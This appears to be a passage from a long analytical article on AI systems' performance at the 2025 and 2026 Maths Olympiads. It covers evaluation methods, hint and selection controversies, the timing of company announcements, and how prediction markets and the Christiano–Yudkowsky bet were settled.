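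Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* objects even to choosing the best of several attempts, which it compares to several students working separately, then meeting and submitting only their best solution. Human scores would probably improve too if the rules allowed that.

The comparison is fair about the amount of work, since writing 32 drafts at once takes far more computing than writing one. It is less convincing about how the answer is chosen, because a student also tries several approaches on scratch paper and has to decide which one to hand in without knowing the marks. Christiano's terms for his bet with Yudkowsky allowed a system to choose by an automatic rule, but did not allow a company to report the best of many full attempts.

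### MathArena's test

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new competitions soon after the problems appear, before developers can train on them. For the 2025 olympiad, it tested six models with the tournament method. Each model wrote 32 draft proofs of a problem and picked a winner. It did this four times per problem, so the judges saw only four of its 128 drafts.

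MathArena wrote its own marking scheme, modelled on the kind the olympiad uses. Two judges marked each proof independently, without knowing which model had written it. MathArena then averaged the four scores instead of taking the highest, so it never chose an answer after seeing the marks.

| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
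| 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

None of the models reached the 19 points needed for bronze. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so Gemini's 13.3 was the best score by a model that was already public.

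Even these scores depended heavily on selecting from repeated attempts. One judge looked briefly at some of the drafts from before the tournaments, found many of them very weak, and estimated that without selection the scores would probably have been below 10% (about four points). If that holds for Gemini, choosing among its own drafts more than tripled its score.

Gemini also came closer to solving some problems than its average scores suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) looked at the best of the four answers instead. By that measure, Gemini solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5, where MathArena had described the remaining faults as relatively minor.

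On Problem 2, however, Gemini scored zero with 128 drafts. If each draft had even a 5% chance of being correct, at least one would have been correct 99.9% of the time. So either each draft had almost no chance of being correct, or the correct ones were eliminated in the tournaments. The judge noticed that some rejected drafts read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors, which suggests that the selection was fairly sensible.

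### Five solutions from the same model

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, got complete solutions to problems 1 to 5 from Gemini without any further training. They attributed the weak first drafts to a limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens (word fragments) per request, which they considered too few for a typical olympiad problem. Gemini nearly always used them all. A tournament among many such drafts doesn't give the model any further chance to finish one.

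Huang and Yang therefore had it work on the same proof over several requests:

1. Gemini writes a solution, under instructions to value rigour and to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. It reviews and improves the solution with a fresh allowance of reasoning.
3. With a different prompt, Gemini acts as a verifier and lists the faults. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification.
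4. It can then review this list and delete any complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

A solution must pass the verifier five times because the verifier makes mistakes. If it missed a certain flaw 30% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, the flaw would survive five checks only 0.2% of the time. But a model that misunderstands a step may well misunderstand it all five times, so the real protection is weaker. Huang and Yang found that rerunning the verifier usually caught a critical error it had missed, but they did not measure how often.

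So the loop could select a proof without a person identifying the correct one. But Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" for each problem, with no limit fixed in advance. Their result is therefore good evidence that Gemini could produce the proofs, but much weaker evidence of how it would have scored with one submission per problem.

### The two hints

In the first two versions of the paper, Gemini solved problems 3, 4 and 5 without problem-specific hints. Huang and Yang told it to use induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry (working with coordinates) on problem 2. Apart from problem 6, which it never solved, Gemini had done worst on these two problems in MathArena's test. Without problems 1 and 2, its total was 21 points, enough for bronze but 14 short of gold.

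Induction proves a claim for every size of a problem by reducing each case to a smaller one. According to Epoch AI, the key to problem 1 is seeing that, in any larger triangle of points, one of the lines must cover a whole side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The hint gave Gemini the kind of argument to look for, but not that observation.

Huang and Yang argued that the hints only reduced the computing needed, since a larger system would try standard methods such as induction anyway. Suppose there are ten standard methods, only one works, and an attempt using it succeeds 20% of the time. A model told which method to use needs 11 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model that picks a method at random each time succeeds on 2% of attempts, so it needs 114. The hint therefore saves about a hundred attempts, which matters little if attempts are unlimited but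 could decide the result if the rules limit them.

The third version, dated 31 July 2025, supports their argument. Huang and Yang deleted the hints from the prompts, left the rest of the code unchanged, and still got solutions to both problems after more sampling. In a later version, they used the same loop with Grok 4 and GPT-5, and each solved all five problems without hints. Grok 4 had averaged only five points in MathArena's test, so the method's benefit was not limited to Gemini.

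### The market on publicly accessible models

The Manifold market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) was a bet on whether the public could use an AI model to produce gold-level solutions once the problems were online. Even quite limited access counted, as long as people outside the laboratory had credibly run the model and obtained the solutions. The experimental models from OpenAI and DeepMind therefore did not qualify.

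The creator resolved the market to "no" on 29 July, calling it a clear case and citing MathArena. A trader asked whether Huang and Yang's paper should have counted, and whether the creator should have left time for people to try clever prompts with older models. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times.

He also objected more broadly that once solutions are online, people who know them can unintentionally steer a model towards them. As an extreme case, he joked that a prompt containing the solutions and asking the model to repeat them would get all six problems right. He had explained months earlier that he wanted as little information as possible to pass from the olympiad to the model, and had wondered whether he should have required solutions generated on 16 and 17 July.

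His decision was reasonable on the evidence he had, because the hinted solutions conflicted with that aim and the others were worth only 21 points. But he acted too quickly. He had promised in his criteria to seek a consensus among traders in complicated cases, and the version without hints came out two days later. That version would not have settled the matter by itself, since Huang and Yang had worked with problems whose solutions were already public. But they had been using their verifier since well before the contest, so it is less likely that they built it around these problems.

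The creator then offered to pay everyone who had bet on yes twice what they would have won, and to admit his mistake, if someone found a prompting strategy that passed two tests. It had to take one of the existing models to gold on the 2025 problems, and exactly the same strategy had to take those models to gold or close to it in 2026. He considered succeeding at both "extraordinarily unlikely".

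An early test suggests that it was more likely than he thought. Huang and Yang report that MathArena, whose judgement the creator trusted, ran their published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The contest took place after they released the code, so they could not have fitted the code to its problems. Gemini scored 57.7% without the loop and 94.5% with it, a score that would have ranked third among 434 contestants. The university contest was easier for Gemini than the olympiad, but the improvement could not have come from hints about the solutions.

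The perfect scores of July 2026 do not meet the terms of the offer because they came from newer models. To meet them, someone would have to run a 2025 model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 2026 problems with the old prompts unchanged. Four full solutions and one more point would be enough for gold. No such run seems to have been published, and there is no sign that the creator has paid any refunds.

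### Tao's case for stating the method first

Terence Tao, an olympiad gold medallist, wrote on Mastodon in July 2025 that what AI can do depends on how people test it, Scientific American reports. He was concerned about testers who rewrite the questions, supply tools, intervene during a run or select the answers by hand. He wanted them to disclose their methods before the contest if they planned to compare AI systems with human contestants.

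Some readers thought this was unfair to OpenAI, which had reported doing none of these things. Others replied that Tao was asking for a better standard, not accusing the company. His request is useful even if every company reports its method honestly, because outsiders also need to know how many tried. If ten companies each have a 10% chance of gold and only the winners announce their results, the public will hear of at least one gold 65% of the time. If companies announced their attempts before the contest, people could count the failures too.

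OpenAI and DeepMind could each submit only one answer per problem, and Epoch AI was most impressed that their models solved five problems this way without a logical gap. A model needs about an 87% chance on each problem to have even a 50% chance of solving all five. The models may have explored many approaches before submitting, but they had to recognise a good proof themselves.

### Hundreds of thousands of attempts, checked by Lean

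Twenty samples is far fewer than ByteDance's Seed Prover used. According to *Seed-Prover*, the system's light level starts 8 to 16 proofs and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, producing 64 to 256 versions. The heavy level does this for each of roughly 5,000 guesses, which allows for 320,000 to 1.28 million proof attempts on a single olympiad problem before the system assembles its final proof.

Revision makes these attempts more productive than the simple formula predicts. Seed Prover solved problem 2 from the 2022 olympiad at the light level, with at most 256 versions. Without revision, it solved the problem only when ByteDance allowed it 8,192 separate attempts.

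Nobody has to choose the correct proof from this large number of attempts, because Lean rejects every invalid one. Extra attempts make the result more expensive but cannot make a wrong proof pass, whereas they can when a model or a tired human marker does the checking.

ByteDance could still choose when to stop. It ran the medium and heavy searches side by side on problem 1 and continued past the olympiad's deadline until it had a fifth proof. Its official result was silver, but with that proof it reached an unofficial gold. The proof is as valid as the other four, but a developer that keeps searching until it succeeds never has to report a failure.

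## When were the results announced, and did the timing affect any bet?

OpenAI announced its 2025 result on the evening of the closing ceremony, nine days before the date the olympiad had given the companies working with it. People who had marked at the contest thought this was rude, and the companies gave different accounts of what the organisers had asked for. The timing made no difference to the main bets on gold, whose deadlines were still weeks or months away. But the date a system attempted the problems does matter when judging a claim, because a system that attempts them late may have learned from published solutions.

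### The 2025 announcements

| July 2025 | Event | Days after the second exam |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 | Students sit the two exams | – |
| 17–18 | Coordinators and team leaders agree the students' marks | 1–2 |
| 19 | Closing ceremony; OpenAI announces its result | 3 |
| 21 | Google DeepMind announces | 5 |
| 23 | ByteDance announces | 7 |
| 28 | Harmonic announces | 12 |

OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company posted its announcement at about 6 p.m. Australian time, after the award ceremony had ended. The post's ID on X, which encodes the time of posting, gives 5:50 p.m. on the Sunshine Coast, where the contest took place. *IMO 2025*, by a volunteer marker who criticized the announcement, also places it after the students got their medals, though by less than an hour.

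Mikhail Samin, who had bet on an AI gold, gave a contrary account. Edwards (2025) reports in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, an Ars Technica article that Creative Collaboration (2025) partly reposted, that a coordinator had told Samin that OpenAI posted before the closing ceremony. This looks like a garbled version of a message from Joseph Myers, one of DeepMind's judges in 2024, who wrote in Jiang's (2025) thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* that OpenAI had announced before the closing *party*. Myers and Samin's coordinator both used the phrase "rude and inappropriate", and both pointed out that OpenAI had not cooperated with the olympiad on testing. The next day, a member of the Lean forum remarked that people on Twitter had picked up the discussion.

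So the students almost certainly had their medals when OpenAI posted. It is less certain that the ceremony was over, because the medals may not have been the last item, and Brown's statement is the only evidence that it had ended.

### What the olympiad asked for

Harmonic said that the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. Edwards gave the same date. The request is well established, since Harmonic was describing one it had received itself, and it kept to the date while its competitors got the publicity. Samin added that the companies had agreed to the date at meetings with olympiad officials on 16 July, but that detail rests on his report.

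OpenAI was not one of those companies. In his first reply to the critics, which Creative Collaboration quotes, Brown said that OpenAI had not been in touch with the olympiad, but that he had told one organiser about the post beforehand. The organiser had asked him to wait until the closing ceremony ended. In the later statement that Willison collected, Brown called the organiser "an IMO board member" and added that nobody had asked OpenAI to wait longer. He also mentioned an email from the olympiad two months earlier about a contest in Lean, so "not in touch" can only have referred to the July result. The two versions agree on what the organiser asked for, but Brown did not name the board member, and no one else has described the conversation.

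Brown's account and Harmonic's can both be true. The Board may have asked its partners to wait until the 28th, while one member, contacted at the last moment by OpenAI, which was outside the arrangement, asked only for the minimum delay. It is a little odd that a board member who knew about the later date would not have mentioned it. If Brown's account is accurate, OpenAI broke no agreement, though it could have learned about the date by asking.

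Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the Board had asked companies to publish only after independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. He did not give a date for the request to expire, but said DeepMind now had permission to publish. DeepMind's Thang Luong told Axios that Google had waited for the olympiad to certify its result, out of respect for the students. According to Creative Collaboration, DeepMind had prepared its announcement for the agreed date and moved it up because of OpenAI's post.

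DeepMind says it had permission, which is credible because the olympiad's president gave the company a statement confirming its score. Willison at first repeated a rumour that DeepMind was waiting for Google's publicity department, but corrected it after reading Hassabis's explanation. It is unclear whether the permission extended to everyone. ByteDance, which also took part by invitation, published two days after DeepMind, while Harmonic waited until the 28th.

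Myers described the mood at the contest more carefully than people who later repeated his account. At the closing party he talked to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general, who was happy for him to say that the jury and coordinators generally found it rude to announce AI results so close to the contest. He added that coordinators generally wanted companies to wait at least a week after the closing ceremony, which would have meant 26 July. He said he was not speaking for the Board and had not discussed the matter with the president. His account is one person's summary of many people's views, though van Huffel's approval and the volunteer marker's blog post both support it.

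### Courtesy to the students

The main complaint was that the students were the centre of attention too briefly. The volunteer marker wrote that they deserved the limelight for much longer than an hour, and that the AI models got press coverage that would otherwise have gone to the students. OpenAI's post also led competing companies to rush out their own results.

The organisers were open about AI's presence. In their closing-day statement, which a participant posted in Jiang's thread, they said that AI companies had presented their work to students at a fringe event, and predicted that the results of the companies' private tests would greatly interest mathematicians and the public. People objected to a company dominating closing day with its own news.

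Members of the Lean forum imposed an embargo on their own discussion of OpenAI's model. In Asher's (2025) thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, Kevin Buzzard called OpenAI's haste "quite distasteful" and complained that the discussion was amplifying the hype. Justin Asher and Jason Rute then proposed to stop discussing the model for about a week, until the other companies had announced their results. The embargo lasted less than a day, because DeepMind published that afternoon and someone asked whether the embargo was over. Thaman started a separate discussion of DeepMind's result and praised the company for respectfully waiting.

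The timing of an announcement doesn't affect whether a proof is correct or how long a model took to write it. OpenAI's five proofs would have earned the same number of points if it had published them on 28 July, and DeepMind's courtesy is not evidence of how long its model ran. A resolver who penalized OpenAI for discourtesy would be settling a different question from the one people had bet on.

A hasty announcement can still leave the evidence weaker for a while. In June, Myers had warned that companies in a hurry might announce results while many of the people best able to comment were busy at the olympiad or travelling home from Australia. Buzzard was nervous about chaos in July, partly because people might have "lots of money" depending on his opinion of whether an AI had met the IMO Grand Challenge. OpenAI posted its result during the period Myers had worried about. But it also published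 its proofs, so experts could read them once they got home, and a resolver who was unsure could wait.

An embargo gives insiders longer to trade on news that the public doesn't have. Hassabis's explanation of why DeepMind "didn't announce on Friday" implies that the company already had its result on 18 July. A screenshot linked in Jiang's thread shows a chat in which someone asks whether DeepMind also got gold and gets the answer "Yes". The screenshot was posted about nine hours before OpenAI's announcement, judging by the post's identification number. Creative Collaboration reports that some prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 at around 18%. At that price, a winning bet on yes would return about 5.6 times the stake. Whether anyone traded on the rumour is unknown, but the timing could have affected who made money without changing how any market settled.

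### Why a late attempt is suspect

The bets have rules against late attempts but not early announcements, because waiting can undo the harm of an early announcement but not of a late attempt. Once solutions are online, a developer may train a model on them, perhaps unknowingly. Freezing the model before the exam prevents this, but people who have read the solutions could still steer the model towards them. The creator of the Manifold market on publicly accessible models was worried about such steering.

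Time also allows repetition. A full attempt under contest rules takes nine hours, so a company with one set of machines can fit in 8 attempts in three days, 18 in a week and 80 in a month. If each attempt has a 10% chance of gold and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises quickly:

| Time available | Full attempts | Chance of at least one gold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 8 | 57% |
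| 1 week | 18 | 85% |
| 30 days | 80 | More than 99.9% |

An early date reduces the opportunity to repeat a test but does not rule it out, because a company with more machines could make just as many attempts in a single day.

Christiano would presume that an attempt was made in good faith if it came within a week of the contest, unless there were clear signs of tuning. He was less willing to presume this for later attempts. Another Manifold market on the same contest set a deadline of one month.

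A fixed deadline is easier to apply, and traders can see in advance which results will be too late. But it treats attempts on the second and twenty-ninth days alike, even though a month is plenty of time to retrain a model on published solutions. Christiano's approach lets him reject a suspicious attempt on the third day and still accept a well-documented one on the twentieth, but traders have to predict how trusting he will be. In 2025 the difference mattered little because all four companies in the timeline had announced within twelve days of the second exam.

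Christiano's presumption depends on when the company made its attempt, not on when it announced the result. If he had counted from the announcement, OpenAI would have fallen within the week, but a company that waited until 28 July, as the olympiad had asked, would have fallen outside it. The rule would have favoured OpenAI, which ignored the students' interests, over a company that respected them.

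To avoid this, a resolver needs evidence of when the attempt ended, such as submission to the olympiad. ByteDance had to submit its proofs by 18 July, so the five days before its announcement cast no doubt on its official score of 30. A company that works alone could publish a digital fingerprint of its answers straight away and the answers themselves after the week set aside for the students. Anyone could then check that the text had not changed.

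### The 2026 announcements

The 2026 olympiad ran from 10 to 21 July in Shanghai, with exams on the 15th and 16th (Australian Maths Trust, *Australia's brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai*, 2026). Axiom Math had posted a perfect score by 17 July, within a day of the second exam and four days before the olympiad ended. It posted its result sooner after the exams than OpenAI had in 2025.

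A score posted that early is unlikely to have come from the coordinators, who normally spend the two days after the exams on the students' scripts. But Axiom's system writes its proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, so Axiom didn't need to wait for the coordinators. The early date also left very little time for contamination. For a bet that accepts formal proofs and a company's own report, Axiom's speed counts in its favour, regardless of what the students thought of it.

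Huawei's result was public by 10:33 p.m. on 21 July, the olympiad's last day, when 中华网 published a short notice, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026). According to the notice, the olympiad had specially invited Huawei's system. It also quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, congratulating the company on a perfect score of 42. The notice reads like publicity material, but the quotation is the clearest sign that the olympiad recognised Huawei's score. Chen reported Xiaohongshu's perfect score 22 hours later.

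Both Chinese companies claimed to be first. The headline of the Huawei notice describes the first perfect score by an "agent", while Xiaohongshu said that no large language model had previously achieved one under official judging. Both claims could be true because they use different categories. The terms of a bet on which company would get a perfect score first would have to specify which kind of system counted, whether the marks had to be official, and whether the date of the attempt or of the announcement decided it.

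It is unclear whether companies had to wait to announce their results in 2026. Neither the Huawei notice nor the olympiad's 2026 annual regulations mention a waiting period. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) describes the rules for receiving the problems and submitting answers, but does not mention a waiting period either.

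The dates suggest that any waiting period was much shorter than in 2025. A week's wait after the olympiad would have lasted until 28 July, but Huawei's result came out on the final day and Xiaohongshu's came out a day later. Huawei probably could not have printed the president's congratulations if it had just defied his request. The olympiad may have asked companies to wait only until the contest ended, or may have made no request at all. Even a request to wait until the end would not show that Axiom broke a rule, because a condition for companies submitting answers to the olympiad would not have bound a company that tested its system independently.

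## How was the Christiano–Yudkowsky wager settled?

Yudkowsky won the bet. After the 2025 contest, Christiano confirmed that an AI had reached gold, and the Manifold market on their bet resolved to yes. The published proofs show that some of Christiano's terms were met, but confirming others requires trusting the companies. Christiano's side prediction, that an AI would probably not solve the hardest problem by 2025, came true.

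### From 45% to yes

In late 2024, traders on Manifold put the chance of yes at about 70%. Their estimate reached 85% around the new year, after OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3, and was still 82% in the spring. Shortly before the contest, it had fallen to 45%.

Traders had several reasons to sell. In a test from late March, leading language models had scored under 5% on the US national olympiad. One trader on Manifold argued that AlphaProof couldn't do combinatorics, had needed days in 2024, and had perhaps been lucky with that year's problem 6. Another worried that companies would prioritize a very good score over meeting the time limit. Christiano's spring terms probably also lowered the price by making a yes based on a late attempt less likely.

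OpenAI's announcement on 19 July took the price to 93%. The rise from 45% multiplied the odds by about sixteen. Most of the remaining doubt was about whether the result would count. One commenter on Christiano's original post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it already satisfied Yudkowsky's own wording, "technical capability existing by end of 2025".

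A later commenter there wrote that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". The comment doesn't give a date or quote Christiano, and it doesn't mention Yudkowsky, who had hoped before the contest that he and Christiano would write up how the debate had settled.

Saved copies of the market's page also show the line "resolved Dec 9, N/A", which looks like a cancelled settlement. The line refers to a sweepstakes version of the market, with cash prizes, which Manifold withdrew in December 2024 while the play-money market continued. An explanation on Manifold was that the criteria were not good enough for a sweepstakes and that the market had been converted hastily.

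### One man's word

The market needed an acknowledgment from only one of the two men to resolve YES. A trader on Manifold called this rule "biased to resolve YES". His example was a model that had trained on the July problems and scored gold on them in December. He put the chance that both men would reject such a result at under 20%.

If each man independently has a 45% chance of rejecting such a result, both reject it about 20% of the time, and the market resolves to yes the other 80%. If the rule had required both men to accept the result, the market would have resolved to yes only about 30% of the time.

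One trader on Manifold also feared that one of the men might admit he was wrong by the letter of the bet but claim to have been right in spirit. Another asked what would happen if Yudkowsky found a result impressive but could not tell whether the system had kept to the time limit. Someone replied that it might then be best to wait for more information, and that it would be surprising if a company met the limit without announcing it. Both companies did state their times.

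The bias did not change the outcome. Christiano had the most reason to say no, because a yes meant he lost the bet, and his terms were stricter than Yudkowsky's wording. Requiring both men to agree would only have added the consent of Yudkowsky, who won.

### Christiano's terms applied to the two claims

The table compares both 2025 results with the main terms that Christiano posted on Manifold. "Public evidence" means that outsiders can check the point using the proofs, the dates or the olympiad's statements.

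| Term | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Credible public announcement | Met on public evidence | Met on public evidence |
| Enough complete solutions for gold | Met on public evidence (published proofs) | Met on public evidence (published proofs, confirmed score) |
| Formal proofs, or informal ones to contestants' standards | Met on public evidence, despite the odd style | Met on public evidence |
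| One final proof per problem, chosen by the system | Company's word | Company's word |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Company's word | Company's word |
| Software and computers in place before 15 July | Met on public evidence (the dates leave little room for doubt) | Met on public evidence (the dates leave little room for doubt) |
| Settings chosen beforehand and not adjusted afterwards | Not testable | Not testable |
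| No choosing the best of many full attempts | Not testable | Not testable |

The rule about fair formalization did not apply, because both models were given the problems in ordinary language. OpenAI's choice of graders did not prevent the wager from being settled either.

The time limit is the most important term that has to be taken on trust, since it would have excluded all three of AlphaProof's solutions in 2024. In that year's discussion, *AI achieves silver medal standard*, a commenter predicted that the three-day running time would fall quickly. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports OpenAI's statement that its model worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours. DeepMind also reported finishing within the limit. Because both companies gave times, Christiano did not have to assume the worst.

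The settings are harder to judge. DeepMind gave its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching olympiad problems, according to its statement on Willison's blog. Christiano's terms allow this if the team wrote the hints before the exam. Adding a hint such as "try induction" after reading problem 1 would have broken the rule against adjusting the system. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a post by Noam Brown saying that OpenAI's method was so new that it surprised many of the company's own researchers. The terms also allow a last-minute system, provided that OpenAI had settled on it by 15 July.

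OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, doesn't give the number of full attempts. It mentions testing "our models" and then describes what "the model" solved, though the change from plural to singular may just be loose wording. DeepMind's submission to the olympiad has a similar limitation, since the coordinators could mark only what they received.

Christiano's presumption of good faith covered these gaps, because both attempts came within a week of the contest and showed no clear sign of tuning. His terms also required only one valid gold. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of meeting every term, there was a 96% chance that at least one did. Yes was therefore the right result under those terms, even for someone with real doubts about either company.

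### No AI solved the "hardest problem"

Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Under his rule, problem 6 normally counted as the hardest, with exceptions for some types of problem.

In 2025, Epoch AI classed problem 6 as combinatorics and problem 3 as number theory, so none of the exceptions applied. No AI system solved problem 6. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said his company's model "knew" it hadn't found a correct solution. Epoch AI inferred from the scores that no language model had found even the right final answer.

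Under the rule, problem 3 counted in 2024 instead of problem 6, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Even if problem 6 had counted, AlphaProof's solution would have exceeded the time limit.

The prediction held, but only by a year. In July 2026, perfect scores were reported for several systems, and a perfect score includes the hardest problem by any definition. That November, a high-school student wrote in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026) that there was "a solid argument that AI has solved the IMO".

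Christiano earned no credit against Yudkowsky for the correct prediction, because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it. If Yudkowsky had said 16% here as well, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.96 / 0.84), or about 0.19 bit, a fifth of what he lost on gold.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome of the bet "not super clear cut" for this reason, arguing that Christiano had largely been doubting that an AI could solve the hardest problem. Christiano's comments under his 2022 post support this well. He explained that his more confident prediction was about the hardest problems, especially ones that need an improvised idea, and that he had raised his probability of gold because medals were a noisy measure of the ability to solve them. He was right about those problems through 2025, but he had also given a probability for gold, the only event for which both men had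 done so.

### How hard were the five problems?

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the two golds revealed little about progress in AI's mathematical ability. Its analysis relies on ratings by Evan Chen, a US team coach, who scores the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Rating | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, problem 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
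| 2025, problem 4 | Number theory | 15 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| 2025, problem 5 | Algebra | 15 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| 2025, problem 2 | Geometry | 20 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| 2025, problem 3 | Number theory | 25 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| A problem from the 2025 US olympiad | Algebra | 30 | Gemini Deep Think, by May 2025 |
| 2024, problem 6 | Algebra | 40 | AlphaProof |
| 2025, problem 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No AI system in 2025 |

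AI had therefore already solved harder problems than any of the five. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. The sixth problem was so hard that failing it also revealed little about a system's ability. A system that could solve problems rated 35 or 40 would have scored the same 35 points as one that could solve nothing rated above 25.

The proofs support this reading. In problem 3, a condition on a function holds for every pair of positive whole numbers, so a contestant can learn a lot by substituting convenient values. Substituting primes makes the rest of the problem manageable, and both models did this. Problem 1 was the easiest for people but gave the models more trouble. Chen's solution reduces the triangle of points to a smaller one in one sentence, while the models wrote paragraphs of algebra.

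Epoch AI's reason for this discount predates the contest. Greg Burnham, who wrote both of its analyses, had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold and said that a gold won by grinding through easy problems wouldn't change his view much. However, he expected the gold to come from a system like AlphaProof rather than a language model. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records that he had given only a 5% chance that a language model would either find a qualitatively creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Two language models then solved problem 3. Burnham noted that more than 15% of the students had solved it, the highest share for a problem 3 in ten years, but he admitted that he hadn't expected language models to get this good at proofs so soon.

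I think Epoch AI is right about the difficulty of the problems, but "we didn't learn much" is too strong. In 2024, DeepMind needed specialised systems, problems translated into formal language, and days of computing. In 2025, two companies each got five complete proofs from models that worked in ordinary language and reportedly finished within the exam's time limit. The methods and reliability had changed considerably, even if the hardest problem these models solved was easier than the hardest one AlphaProof solved.

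### What Christiano lost

Most of Christiano's 8% estimate came from the possibility that an easy exam would let an AI win gold. In his 2025 comments on Manifold, he described a system that could do problems 1 and 4, geometry, and some of the more mechanical kinds of algebra and number theory. He thought it would win gold in 10–20% of years. At that rate, it would have a 34–59% chance of at least one gold in four independent contests.

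The 2025 gold result only partly fits this description. The exam was unusually easy apart from problem 6, but the students found it easy too, and the gold threshold rose to 35. The systems that reached gold were language models, not the traditional theorem prover he had mainly feared. He was right, though, that hard combinatorics would be beyond them.

Yudkowsky should keep the point even if the exam was easy. Forecasters have to be scored on the event they named, and Christiano had already included the chance of an easy exam in his 8%. If bad luck with the exam could excuse Christiano, Yudkowsky could ask for similar allowances whenever an AI narrowly missed gold on a hard one. People would then argue about which exam was fair, which a bet with written terms is supposed to prevent.

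Christiano had also written in 2022 about how such a result would change his view of AI. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction as for a clearer win, but somewhat less. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would then have risen from 25% to something below 40%, if nothing else had changed in the meantime. But a great deal had changed, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* observed that many people were already far above 40% for 2040, and that some put 40% on dates like 2029.

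Christiano had raised his estimate in 2021 after studying old IMO papers, without seeing any new AI results, so he later said that the change was not really about AI forecasting. The change still reduced his loss by at least one bit, because he would have lost two bits or more on a gold at his earlier figure of "less than 4%".

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and he didn't blame the rest of his forecasting error mainly on the exam. By his own expectations, progress that fast should happen about one time in ten, which is close to the 8% chance he had given to gold. A single result can't establish that 8% was a bad estimate, though it does favour Yudkowsky's 16%.

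Other people had given higher probabilities. A commenter who said 30% in 2022, on little more than intuition, scored 0.9 bit better than Yudkowsky. The early Manifold price of 40% did even better, although that market could resolve on either man's word, which made a yes slightly more likely. Some of the people closest to the work were more doubtful. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalled that Brown had asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would win IMO gold, and that he had thought it really unlikely in 2025.

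## Why did other markets settle the same event differently?

Polymarket also had a question about an AI gold in 2025, and people traded about $1 million on it. Its title, reproduced in Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?*, matches what newspapers reported that July. But around the 31 December deadline, five months after OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their scores, a share that would pay $1 if the question resolved to yes cost a tenth of a cent.

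Traders knew the news, but the rules under the market's title named two organisations as the source for settlement, and neither ever declared that an AI had won. Kalshi's question had the same weakness. In other bets, a person decided the outcome, or an extra condition, such as a requirement for open-source code, excluded the 2025 systems.

### Two sources that never declared a winner

Struct, a site that tracks trades on Polymarket, counts 929 traders in the 2025 question and reproduces its rules. The market resolves to yes if "any AI gets a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad" by the end of 2025, and otherwise to no. The resolution sources are the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, and the market resolves to yes if either "demonstrates that an AI has won the challenge/prize" by then.

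Neither was likely to do so. The Grand Challenge was already inactive by late 2024, and its rules called for open-source software that writes proofs in Lean. The AIMO Prize was still running, but its $5 million grand prize was for a "publicly-shared AI model" capable of winning IMO gold, according to both XTX Markets, which funds it, and the Oxford Mathematical Institute. OpenAI and DeepMind kept their 2025 models private, so neither could have won the prize, whatever its score.

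An open model with a gold-level score would not have been enough to win the AIMO prize either, because the organisers' rules require a performance in a competition they have approved. A comment on Manifold lists DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, among the systems with a gold-level score on the 2025 problems. DeepSeek released it that November, about a month before Polymarket's deadline, but a developer's report of a good score doesn't meet the organisers' condition.

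A trader could read Polymarket's rules in three ways:

- An AI has to receive an actual medal. The olympiad gives medals only to students, so the answer is no, and no AI could have changed it.
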